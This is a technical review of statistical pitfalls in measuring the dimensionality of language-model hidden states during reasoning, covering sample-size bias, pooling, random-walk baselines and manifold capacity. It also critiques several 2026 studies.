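1/measured PR = [N × L² + N(N − 1) × L²/true PR] / (N² × L²) ≈ 1/N + 1/true PR

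With 50 rows and a true PR of 50, the 50 self-pairs add 50L² to the sum, while the other 2,450 pairs add only 49L² in total.

The formula assumes independent rows of equal length, columns of equal size, and large values of N, d and the true PR. If the rows differ in length, 1/N becomes 1/(ψN), where ψ is the square of the mean squared length divided by the mean fourth power of the length. For example, if a tenth of the steps have squared length 11 and the rest have squared length 1, ψ is 2²/13, or 0.31, so 200 steps are equivalent to about 62 steps of equal length. The estimate for a true PR of 50 would then be about 28, compared with 40 if all 200 steps had equal length.

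Groups of different sizes can have different measured PRs even when their true PRs are equal. Suppose a model solves 400 problems and fails 100, and the final steps have a true PR of 50 in both groups. The measured PR would be about 44 for the solved problems and 33 for the failed ones, and a researcher might conclude that failed reasoning is simpler. Using a random sample of 100 solved problems would make the bias equal in both groups but would not remove it.

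### Leaving out the self-pairs

Chun and colleagues propose a correction that averages only over distinct rows. If the mean were known to be zero, the numerator would be the average product of two different rows' squared lengths, and the denominator would be the average of (x_i · x_j)² over pairs of different rows. In practice the mean is estimated from the same rows, which introduces more terms in which a row repeats. They therefore expand the centred formula into terms that involve up to four rows and require the rows in each term to be different, so the method needs at least four rows. The same rule can apply to columns.

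Solving the formula for the true PR is simpler, but it requires the rows to have equal lengths. For 50 rows, a measured value of 45 converts to 450 and 46 converts to 575, so a slight departure from equal lengths would change the answer greatly. The distinct-row average doesn't need this assumption, but it has a small bias because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is not unbiased.

Chun and colleagues tested the estimator on artificial data with a true PR of 50. Each entry in the data table was the inner product of 50 random numbers for its row and 50 for its column, plus noise. They varied the number of rows while holding the columns at 100, and the number of columns while holding the rows at 200. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sizes and was slightly off only for very small tables. For 200 rows and 100 columns, the formula predicts an uncorrected value of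 about 29. Noise made up only 0.4% of each entry's variance, so the experiment tested the sampling correction but not performance on noisy data.

They also tried the estimator on Llama 3, using the last-token states of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The true PR is unknown there, so they could check only whether the estimate changed with the number of sentences. The uncorrected estimate changed a lot. Correcting for columns didn't help, since all 4,096 were available, and correcting for rows alone worked as well as correcting for both. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the uncorrected PR was far too low, but it still rose towards the middle layers and then fell. Small samples can therefore preserve the shape of a layer-by-layer curve while flattening it. With 48 rows, layers with true PRs of 50 and 100 would have uncorrected estimates of about 24 and 32.

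The PR can also remain low after these checks. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, studied the token at the end of the prompt where chat models compute whether to refuse a request. Over 240 texts, the PR there was 14.7 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, 8.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Reblitz-Richardson then shuffled each column independently, which keeps each column's variance but removes the correlations between columns. The measured PRs were 4% to 7% of those from the shuffled tables, and well below the PRs of the same texts at the tokens that carry the request. Correcting OLMo's 14.7 for the 240 rows raises it only to about 15.7, so the sample size doesn't explain why it is low.

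Reblitz-Richardson used to treat any participation ratio (PR) below 30 as too low for some of the tests, but dropped this fixed threshold. With 64 samples the PR can't exceed 63, and states that were not unusually low-dimensional had PRs between 22 and 29.

The bootstrap, the usual way to estimate uncertainty, makes the bias worse. It draws N rows from the table with replacement, so some rows appear more than once. Pairs of identical copies act like extra self-pairs, which roughly doubles the 1/N term. With 200 rows and a true PR of 50, the original table gives about 40, but the bootstrap samples centre on about 33. Reblitz-Richardson therefore draws smaller subsets without repeats.

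### How pooling changes the answer

Noise raises the PR because it spreads a little variance over every direction. Noise here means variation that the researcher doesn't want to count, such as the part of a hidden state that reflects a single token rather than the whole step. It isn't measurement error, because the same text always produces the same hidden states, apart from rounding.

Averaging over T tokens reduces this variation, because the covariance of the mean is B + W/T, with B the part shared by the step's tokens and W the token-specific part. Suppose that the shared part has variance 1 in each of ten directions, and the token-specific part has variance 0.1 in all 1,000 dimensions. For single tokens, ten eigenvalues are 1.1 and 990 are 0.1, so

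PR = (10 × 1.1 + 990 × 0.1)² / (10 × 1.1² + 990 × 0.1²) = 110²/22 = 550

Averaging over 20 uncorrelated tokens cuts the noise variance to 0.005, which gives a participation ratio of 15²/10.125, or about 22. The table shows the effect of other step lengths.

| Tokens averaged | Noise variance per direction | PR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 550 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 83 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 22 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 12 |

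Two researchers could therefore report 550 and 22 dimensions for the same steps in the same model, because one kept the last token and the other took the mean. Similarly, if wrong solutions had longer steps than right ones, their averaged vectors would have a lower PR even if the shared part were identical. Averaging has less effect when neighbouring tokens are correlated. With the correlation of 0.8 from the earlier example of a 20-token step, the PR of the means is about 170.

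A small sample also makes the effect of pooling look smaller than it is. With 500 steps, the measured participation ratio would be about 262 for single tokens and 21 for means of 20 tokens.

### Split halves and collapsed models

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, had to rule out noise before comparing the PR of different models. Each row of the table was a model's state for one token, averaged over a set of contexts, and some noise remained after averaging. The variation between contexts differed by a factor of 700 across the models and tended to be larger in the better ones, so noise alone could have made better models look higher-dimensional.

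To remove noise from the token averages, Oskin split the contexts into two halves and computed every token's average separately in each. Oskin then replaced the ordinary covariance matrix with the covariance between the two tables of averages, which keeps the variation both halves share while independent noise averages out. The PR of every model changed by less than 1, so noise did not cause the differences. However, both halves contain the same tokens, so the split does not correct the bias from having a limited number of rows. Chun and colleagues address both problems by taking the factors of each product from separate measurements as well as from distinct rows.

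The eight models shared one small design but were trained with different starting weights and data order. Five trained normally, and three ended up much worse at predicting text. Oskin also scored the models' legibility by how many of the eight tokens that most strongly activate a unit could be identified from the model's weights.

| Models | Mean PR, first five layers | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|
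| Five that trained normally | 98 to 107 | 34% to 38% |
| Three that trained poorly | 30 to 46 | 41% to 49% |

All three poor models appeared more legible than any of the good ones. Oskin attributes this to the collapse of their representations onto few directions, which left less variety to predict. In one of them, the PR at layer 1 was 1.1 out of a possible 768. A low dimension or a high interpretability score can therefore result from damage, and neither is informative without a measure of the model's performance.

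The natural way to split a step vector is to divide the step's tokens into two halves, but this works only if the noise in the halves is independent. In the example with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring tokens, comparing the odd-numbered tokens of a 20-token step with the even-numbered ones would leave 98% of the noise that remains in the full average. Comparing the first ten tokens with the last ten would leave 45%, and leaving a gap between the halves would reduce it further.

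### Steps from one trace are not independent samples

Correlated rows behave like partial copies of one another. The argument from inner products extends to them. If ρ is the correlation between two rows, the same in every direction, then approximately

1/measured PR ≈ average of ρ² over all pairs + 1/true PR

where the pairs include each row with itself. For independent rows only these self-pairs count, and the average is 1/N as before.

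Suppose there are 100 traces of five steps each, and any two steps of the same trace have a correlation of 0.7. The average of ρ² is (1 + 4 × 0.49)/500, so the 500 rows count as about 169 independent rows. A true PR of 50 would be estimated as about 39. With only the self-pairs removed, the estimate is still only about 42, because pairs of different steps from the same trace inflate the denominator. To recover 50, the average has to use only pairs of rows from different traces.

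*Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) reports a similar equivalence for models of brain activity. Recording a network's correlated states for a limited time lowers the PR, and the formula for this effect has the same form as the one for observing a limited number of independent states.

Taking one vector from each trace avoids the problem but leaves fewer rows. *Intention Collapse* (2026) does this with the state just before the answer. Because it has far fewer examples than dimensions, it also checks whether trends in the PR agree with those from TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator. Agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, since intrinsic dimension and the PR can follow different trends at any sample size.

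### What a random walk looks like

The extreme case is a table made from a single trace. Suppose the state follows a random walk, moving at each step by a random amount in a random direction, unrelated to all earlier moves. In a space with far more dimensions than steps, almost every move is at right angles to all the others. The path has no preferred direction and follows no plan, yet its PR is very low.

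Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the eigenvalues to explain why the weights of a neural network seem to follow a low-dimensional path during training. Along the k-th principal component, the walk traces a cosine wave with k half-cycles. Independent moves contain slow and fast waves in equal strength. Adding the moves up to get positions divides each wave's amplitude by its frequency, and so its variance by the frequency squared. For a long walk, the k-th eigenvalue is therefore proportional to 1/k². Since the sum of 1/k² is π²/6 and the sum of 1/k⁴ is π⁴/90,

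PR = (π²/6)² / (π⁴/90) = 90/36 = 2.5

The first principal component accounts for 61% of the variance and the first two account for 76%, although the walk never repeats a direction. In a simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the eigenvalues closely matched the predicted ones, except for the smallest.

For N positions, their expression for the eigenvalues is 1/(2 − 2 cos(πk/N)), with k running from 1 to N − 1. Summing these and their squares gives

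PR = 5(N² − 1)/(2N² + 7)

which is 2.1 for five steps and 2.4 for ten. Five unrelated vectors in so many dimensions would give 4. A PR of 2 or 3 within one trace is thus what a walk without any structure would produce, and it can't show that reasoning follows a simple path. A smooth curve in a plot is no better evidence, because a random walk drawn on its first two principal components forms a parabola. If the moves also share a constant drift, the first component captures the drift and the PR falls towards 1 as the walk gets longer.

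Neighbour-based estimates are low too. The distance between two positions grows as the square root of the number of steps between them. The number of positions within distance r of a given one therefore grows as r², as it does on a flat sheet, so the estimated dimension is about 2. In the middle of a long walk, the Levina–Bickel estimator with 20 neighbours gives 2.4. TwoNN fails here, as it does on evenly spaced points, because the positions just before and just after a point are about equally far from it.

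Hidden states may tend to return to an average position instead of moving like a free random walk, and this changes the baseline. If successive states have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation decays with distance, the average of ρ² over 200 states is 0.023, which caps the PR at about 44. The baseline therefore has to match how the states move in the actual trace.

*Progressive Cramming* (2026) builds such a baseline for the paths that vectors follow when a model compresses text, which are not reasoning traces. It creates random walks by shuffling the lengths of the real steps and giving each a random direction, then counts the principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance in the real paths and in the random walks. For a model with 135 million parameters, the real paths needed 13.1 components and the random walks 14.7, so most of the apparent low dimensionality would also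 appear in a random walk with the same step lengths. For Llama-3.1-8B, the real paths needed 82.8 components and the random walks 51.3, so the real paths were higher-dimensional than chance, though 82.8 is still small compared with the model's width.

Comparing the states with unrelated random vectors is a weaker test, because those vectors have no correlation over time. *Chaos in reason* (2026) estimates the correlation dimension of chain-of-thought trajectories, which measures how quickly the share of pairs of points within a given distance grows with that distance. States from the first layer looked much like random vectors, while those from the last layer had a low dimension, which the paper interprets as a sign of deterministic chaos. But a random walk also has a low correlation dimension, about 2, and isn't deterministic. The comparison with random vectors therefore can't rule out that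 correlation over time alone produced the low dimension.

The same concern applies when a table mixes many traces. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates intrinsic dimension from 50 GSM8K problems with up to 30 tokens each, using the 20 nearest neighbours of every state. Each state has up to 29 others from the same trace. If these make up most of its neighbours, the estimate mainly reflects how the state moves from token to token. Excluding neighbours from the same trace would show how much this affects the estimate.

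Longer traces don't make up for having few of them. If 100 independent random walks start from the same point, the PR of their pooled positions is about 150, or 1.5 per walk, whether each walk has 50 steps or 5,000.

### What to report with a participation ratio

- Give the number of rows for every group and layer, and compare groups of equal size. Print N − 1 and the PR of the column-shuffled table next to the result.
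- Give the number of traces and the number of steps per trace. Compute the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a subset of whole traces without repeats.
- State whether the analysis subtracts the overall mean, each trace's own mean or nothing. Subtracting each trace's mean removes differences between problems and leaves only movement within a trace. Also report the PR before and after standardising the columns. For one set of states, Reblitz-Richardson found that standardising raised it from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama-3.1-8B.
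- Name the layer and the tokens that make up each step vector, with the distribution of step lengths. Repeat the measurement with another pooling method, such as the last token if the main result uses the mean.
- Report the PR with and without the finite-sample correction, and say whether the correction excludes pairs from the same trace. If a split-half estimate removes noise, describe how the halves were separated.
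- Run the same code on random walks that match the traces in number, length and size of moves, and on a mean-reverting version if the real states keep returning to an average. Report the accuracy of each model next to its PR, since a collapsed model can have a low value too.

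## What dimensionality measurements have shown about reasoning

The participation ratio (PR) depends on how much hidden states vary in each direction, while a linear probe depends on whether two classes overlap. A label can therefore be easy to read and still have almost no effect on the PR. Suppose a table has 101 uncorrelated columns. The first has a mean of 1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 100 columns have a variance of 100 each and no relation to the label. The first column's variance is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, so

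PR = (100 × 100 + 1.01)² / (100 × 100² + 1.01²) = 100.02

A probe that uses only the first column makes almost no errors, because each class mean lies ten standard deviations from the boundary. Removing the label from that column, leaving only the noise, would lower the participation ratio (PR) by 0.02. Moving the class means to 100 and −100 would lower the PR to 3.96 without making the probe more accurate.

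The example also shows that reducing a table to its largest principal components before probing is risky, since keeping 100 of the 101 components would discard the label column.

The spread in the other columns does matter when a probe has to find the right direction from few rows. Suppose a probe trains on 100 rows of each class with a penalty so strong that its weights point from one class average to the other. The averages differ by 2 in the first column. In each of the other columns they differ only by chance, typically by 1.4, and these chance differences together form a vector of length 14. The probe's AUROC on new rows would be about 0.51. Standardising the columns first would raise it to about 0.98.

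### Manifold capacity

Manifold capacity theory makes this dependence on spread exact. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky introduced it in 2018, and researchers first applied it to vision, speech and early language models. A manifold here is the cloud of states that share a label. The theory gives the number of random directions of the hidden state one must keep for a flat boundary to be likely to separate two clouds.

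The calculation begins by flipping the sign of every row in one class. A boundary through the origin separates the classes if its weight vector has a positive inner product with every row of the resulting table. The rows also span a cone, which contains every sum of them with non-negative weights. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use the formula

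N* = the average squared length of the projection of t onto the cone

capacity = 2/N*

where t is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and N* is the required number of random directions. If the two classes are single points at m and −m, the flipped rows coincide and the cone is a single ray. A random vector projects onto a ray half of the time, which gives N* = 0.5 and a capacity of 4. If 256 flipped rows are all at right angles to one another, N* is 128 and the capacity is 0.016. This agrees with Cover's result that a boundary in n dimensions can produce half of all labellings of 2n points.

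Between these extremes, the dimension of the spread within each class matters. Let the class centres lie at distance 1 on either side of the origin, and let the states of each class lie at distance R from their centre, spread over k further directions. With many rows,

N* ≈ (k + 1) × R²/(1 + R²)

For R = 1, raising k from 10 to 100 raises N* from 5.5 to 50.5 and lowers the capacity from 0.36 to 0.04. In the table with 101 columns, the other columns put the rows about 100 units from their class centre. For this table, N* is about 100 and the capacity is about 0.02, although a trained probe predicts the label almost perfectly.

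Measuring capacity requires no training, penalty or choice of test set. But any property that separates the classes raises it, including a confound. Unstructured data gives a capacity of about 4 divided by the number of rows, so comparisons need tables with the same number of rows.

### A brief rise in separability during reasoning

Chun, Polo and Chung used capacity to follow intermediate results through a reasoning trace. They gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning 256 logical expressions like ((True and False) or (True xor True)), but with 31 operations each. The model solved the operations one at a time in a fixed format. It got 99.2% of the final answers right, compared with 59% when it had to answer immediately. For each operation and each marked point in the trace, they grouped the 256 hidden states by whether the operation's result was true or false and calculated the capacity.

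At layer 20, the capacity for an operation rose sharply just before the model wrote the operation's result and then fell back. It rose again, less strongly, when the model used that result in a later operation. The accuracy of linear probes on the same states stayed above 90% during the next two operations, while the capacity dropped almost to the random baseline. Chun, Polo and Chung conclude that a probe detects information the model retains, while capacity detects information that is ready for use.

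The peak before the written result is less informative. The state there has to favour "True" or "False" as the next word, so any model that answers correctly should separate the two. The second peak could have the same cause if the model were about to repeat the earlier result. To rule this out, the researchers told the model to leave out the earlier values and, in a stricter version, to replace the whole line of logic with asterisks. The capacity for the earlier results still rose.

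Correlation between input and output labels complicates this test. If the two inputs of an "and" operation are independent and equally likely to be true or false, each has a correlation of 0.58 with the output. A model preparing the output would therefore separate the inputs to some extent. For "xor" the correlation is zero, so analyzing only those operations would remove the overlap. Chun, Polo and Chung found one consistent direction for left-hand inputs and a different one for right-hand inputs, which is evidence against this explanation.

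The pattern also appeared in a second task, in which the model compared facts about an applicant with a list of criteria, including when it wrote its reasoning in free sentences. It also held for two other models on the logical expressions, although one, gpt-oss-20b, got only 78.1% of the final answers right. All of these tasks have a fixed tree of operations, and the researchers leave open whether the result holds for competition mathematics or much larger models.

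They interpret the fall in capacity as a way of saving room, since keeping every result separable would use up the available directions. But 31 results need at most 31 directions, and a hidden state has thousands. Capacity could also have fallen either because the class centres moved closer together or because the states began to vary more in other ways as the model started the next operation. Reporting the distance between the centres separately from the spread of the states would distinguish these two causes.

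### How the studies measured dimension

Several groups have estimated the dimension of hidden states during reasoning. For instance, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, compared traces before and after removing steps that the answer did not need. The studies differ in the estimator and, more importantly, in what each row of the data matrix represents.

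| Study | Estimator | Rows | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chun, Polo and Chung | PR and TwoNN | One state per expression | Both about 10 | Other points in the trace |
| *Intention Collapse* | PR, checked with TwoNN and Levina–Bickel | 200 questions, one state each | Differences between prompts | Samples of 25 to 150 questions |
| Ma and colleagues | Nearest neighbours (20) | All tokens of one trace | Often below 10 | Shuffled order, other prompts, shorter traces |
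| *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* | Levina–Bickel (20 neighbours) | Up to 1,500 tokens from 50 traces | Lowest in the middle layers | Other layers |
| Chowdhury and Manocha | PR by default | One vector per trace | 11.3 to 16.2, down from 18.7 to 24.1 | Full traces and removed steps |

### About ten dimensions throughout a trace

Chun, Polo and Chung report that the participation ratio (PR) and the TwoNN estimate both stayed near 10 throughout the trace. Each row comes from a different expression, so correlation between successive tokens can't lower the estimate. If all 256 expressions contributed a row, the finite-sample formula raises a PR of 10 only to 10.4, so sampling doesn't explain the low value. The TwoNN estimate may be somewhat too low, because the method underestimates the dimension of even eight-dimensional surfaces.

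The researchers take the low dimension as a sign that the model keeps only a few results separable at a time. The PR can't show this. Suppose that ten directions have a variance of 100 and that the model also keeps all 31 results, each in its own direction with a variance of 1. The PR would be

(10 × 100 + 31)² / (10 × 100² + 31) = 10.6

compared with 10 if the model had discarded them all. The probes' high accuracy shows that at least the recent results are still there. A low value is also unsurprising for states taken at the same formatting token of the same template, in expressions built from two truth values and three operators. Measuring the PR at the same tokens while the model copies an expression without solving it would show how much of the low dimension comes from the material.

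### Dimension and correctness in the same states

*Intention Collapse* measures the PR and trains probes for correctness on the same hidden states, which is needed to test whether the two are related. It covers Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on GSM8K and two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge and AQUA-RAT. For each model and dataset, it uses 200 questions and three prompts, which ask for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, or a long ramble that does not solve the problem. The hidden states come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so the results concern how a model prepares to reason and not the reasoning steps themselves.

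The study used equal sample sizes and a single state per question, which avoids the two most common sources of bias. It also recalculated the PR for random subsets of 25, 50, 100 and 150 questions, and the main differences between prompts kept their direction. This checks the order of the values but not their size, since small samples shrink the differences. TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator agreed on the direction of the largest differences.

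Prompt wording remains a confound. On GSM8K, the direct-answer prompt ends with "Answer:", the step-by-step prompt with "Solution:" and the rambling prompt with "Stream of consciousness:". These endings alone could cause a difference in PR, since the measured state is that of the last token. Testing several phrasings of each instruction, all with the same ending, would separate the effect of the instruction from that of its wording.

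The probes were trained on 120 questions with tens of thousands of input columns. As expected from Cover's count, they fitted the training data almost perfectly, with an AUROC always between 0.95 and 1.00. On the 40 test questions, the AUROC averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark was 0.69 for direct answers and 0.57 for step-by-step reasoning. The drop makes sense, because with written reasoning the outcome also depends on what the model writes next. The individual figures are very uncertain. For Mistral-7B on AQUA-RAT with step-by-step reasoning, the AUROC is 0.75 in one table and 0.54 in another. The model solved only 13% of those questions, so a test set of 40 contains about five correct answers.

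The paper plots its participation ratios (PRs) against sample size, but the table that should list them is missing. The paper therefore doesn't establish whether states with a higher PR are easier or harder to probe. Its author acknowledges that the PR misses clusters and curvature, that the models ran with weights rounded to 4 bits, which can shift the PR values, and that all the relationships are correlations.

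### The collapse within single traces

Ma and colleagues make the broadest claim, that a model's states collapse onto low-dimensional surfaces whenever it reasons. They tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on general questions from MMLU and let them write up to 15,000 tokens. For each question and layer, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the path formed by the states of successive tokens. Their estimator uses each state's 20 nearest neighbours, including the distances between those neighbours. The estimate fell in deeper layers and settled below ten in many models.

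The dimension falls from layer to layer, but the results don't show that the states become simpler as a solution progresses. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reports that the intrinsic dimension stays constant across reasoning steps, and that several non-linear methods give the same result. This agrees with the flat estimates from the logical expressions.

A random walk looks low-dimensional when the table is made from one path, with an estimate of 2.4 under the Levina–Bickel formula with 20 neighbours. A value of eight is well above that, so it is not evidence of special organisation. Ma and colleagues ran three controls, none of which was a random walk. They report that the controls did not reproduce the stable, compact surfaces. This is puzzling for the first control, which shuffled the order of the tokens in each path, because the estimator uses only the distances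 between states, and reordering the rows of a table doesn't change them. Their second quantity, the information volume, doesn't depend on order either. Shuffling the text and running it through the model again would have been a real control, but the description doesn't suggest that they did this.

A simple test would be to exclude neighbours that are close in time. In a random walk, the 20 nearest neighbours of a state are the ten positions before it and the ten after it. Excluding 50 positions on each side leaves neighbours that are all almost equally far away, and the Levina–Bickel estimate rises from 2.4 to about 24. If the states keep returning to a small surface, they have close neighbours from other parts of the trace, so the estimate should change little.

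The decline with depth is the more robust part of the result. Ma and colleagues found it in all four families, and the number of rows doesn't explain it because every layer processes the same tokens. It could still reflect a change in how closely successive states resemble one another, and a random walk matched to each layer's step lengths would show whether it does. Their comparison with the model's fixed word vectors, whose dimension came close to the full width, is less helpful because it compares a whole vocabulary of separate words with consecutive points on one path.

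Because low dimension alone did not predict performance, Ma and colleagues combined it with two other quantities in a score for "reasoning health":

score = ln(D_world) × V / e^(0.1 × D_stim)

D_world is the dimension of the fixed word vectors, D_stim the dimension of the paths, and V the information volume. The rank correlation between this score and benchmark results exceeded 0.9 on every benchmark. They compared the full score with D_stim alone and with D_stim and V together. A baseline that uses only the number of parameters would be more revealing, since larger models usually do better on benchmarks. To see how size enters the score, suppose that a path has r directions with variance v each and that the hidden states have d columns. Then

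V = (r/2) × ln(1 + d × v)

so V grows with the width of the model even if the path has the same shape. Prasad and colleagues warn that their own measure, the number of parameters needed to learn a task, may reflect artifacts of particular model families or datasets, and the same caution applies here. Ma and colleagues describe their score as correlational and note that the last token's state captures only part of the computation.

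### The dip in the middle layers

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* also compares layers, mainly in Qwen3-8B, but pools the states from 50 GSM8K problems. The estimated dimension was lowest in the middle layers, which the paper links to a stage in which the model turns words into abstract rules. The paper used at most 30 tokens per problem, so the states cover only the opening of each solution. For Janet's ducks, 30 tokens would reach little further than the first subtraction.

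All layers again have the same rows, so a difference in sample size can't produce the dip, but a change in the type of neighbour could. In the early layers a state mostly reflects its own token, as Jeong and colleagues found for common words, so the nearest neighbours of "the" will often be occurrences of "the" in other solutions. If the middle layers reflect the problem more than the word, more of the neighbours will come from the same solution, which by itself lowers the estimate. This conjecture is easy to test by counting how many of the 20 neighbours come from the same problem at each layer.

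The best evidence for the paper's interpretation comes from its probes. The researchers wrote word sequences in six patterns, such as "cat dog dog cat" for ABBA, using two vocabularies with no words in common. They trained a classifier on one vocabulary and tested it on the other, so it couldn't succeed by recognising words. Its input was the update that a layer adds to the hidden state. The patterns were easiest to identify in roughly the layers where the dimension was low, and the last visible word became harder to identify there.

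However, the two measurements come from different material. The dimension describes states from arithmetic solutions, while the probes describe updates from artificial sequences, with 120 sequences in each vocabulary. The two results occur at the same depth in the model, but neither shows that the low dimension makes the patterns readable. Estimating the dimension of the updates used for the probes would give a closer comparison. The paper reports broadly the same results for four other models and notes that it mostly studied mathematical and symbolic tasks.

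### Dimension after removing steps

Chowdhury and Manocha shortened reasoning traces by deleting steps one at a time, as long as the model still gave the same answer. They call what remains the minimal core. Across six benchmarks and four models, they could remove 46% of the steps on average. The shortened traces reproduced the original answer in 86% of cases. Given the procedure, this figure should be 100%, so the model may sometimes have answered differently when rerun.

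For the three models whose hidden states they could access, they averaged the last layer's states over each step and then averaged the steps, which gave one vector per trace. They report that this reduced the "estimated intrinsic dimensionality" by 34%, and they describe the participation ratio as the default estimator.

| Dataset | PR, full trace | PR, core | PR, removed steps | Probe accuracy, full trace | Probe accuracy, core |
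|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 18.7 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| MATH-500 | 24.1 | 16.2 | 27.5 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 21.8 | 15.0 | 25.7 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| StrategyQA | 20.5 | 13.4 | 23.6 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

This result would probably hold after correcting for sample size. Each trace supplies one full vector and one core vector, so the two tables have the same number of rows, and the rows come from different problems. If MATH-500 contributed 500 traces, the corrected values would be about 25.3 and 16.7, a slightly larger drop than between the uncorrected values. Random walks are not a concern either, because neither table contains successive states.

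Averaging doesn't explain the drop in PR. A core has 5.3 steps on average and a full trace has 9.9, so averaging over fewer steps should leave nearly twice as much step-specific variation in the core vectors. That would normally raise both total variance and PR, but the variance fell by 26% to 37%. The removed steps, which are similar in number to the core steps, had the highest PR on all four datasets.

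The same pattern could still appear if the selected sentences were simply less varied. For Janet's problem, the model might give the same answer with only "She sells 9 eggs at 2 dollars each, so 9 × 2 = 18". If most cores consist of closing calculations like this one, their vectors will be similar because the sentences are similar. Restatements of the question, which vary with its topic, will be among the removed steps. The lower PR would then reflect the selected text and would not show that the model's reasoning occupies fewer directions.

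This selection could also explain the higher probe accuracy, because a closing step contains the answer. The accuracies are hard to judge without the share of correct answers in the test data. If a model solved 90% of the problems, always predicting "correct" would score 0.90, more than any probe in the table.

Chowdhury and Manocha compared their cores with random selections of steps when they tested whether the answer survived, but not when they compared dimensions. With about half of the steps deleted, greedy deletion preserved the answer in 79% of cases and random deletion in 47%. The comparison of dimensions covers full traces, cores, removed steps and a weighted average of all steps, in which a step counts for more if deleting it makes the original answer less likely. This average had a dimension of 14.6, close to the 13.9 of the cores, but the weighting probably favours much the same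 steps. Random selections of the same length would probably have a higher PR than the cores, since they also contain the varied material. A stricter comparison would use the last five steps of every trace. If those had the same low PR as the cores, the position and type of the sentences would explain the drop.
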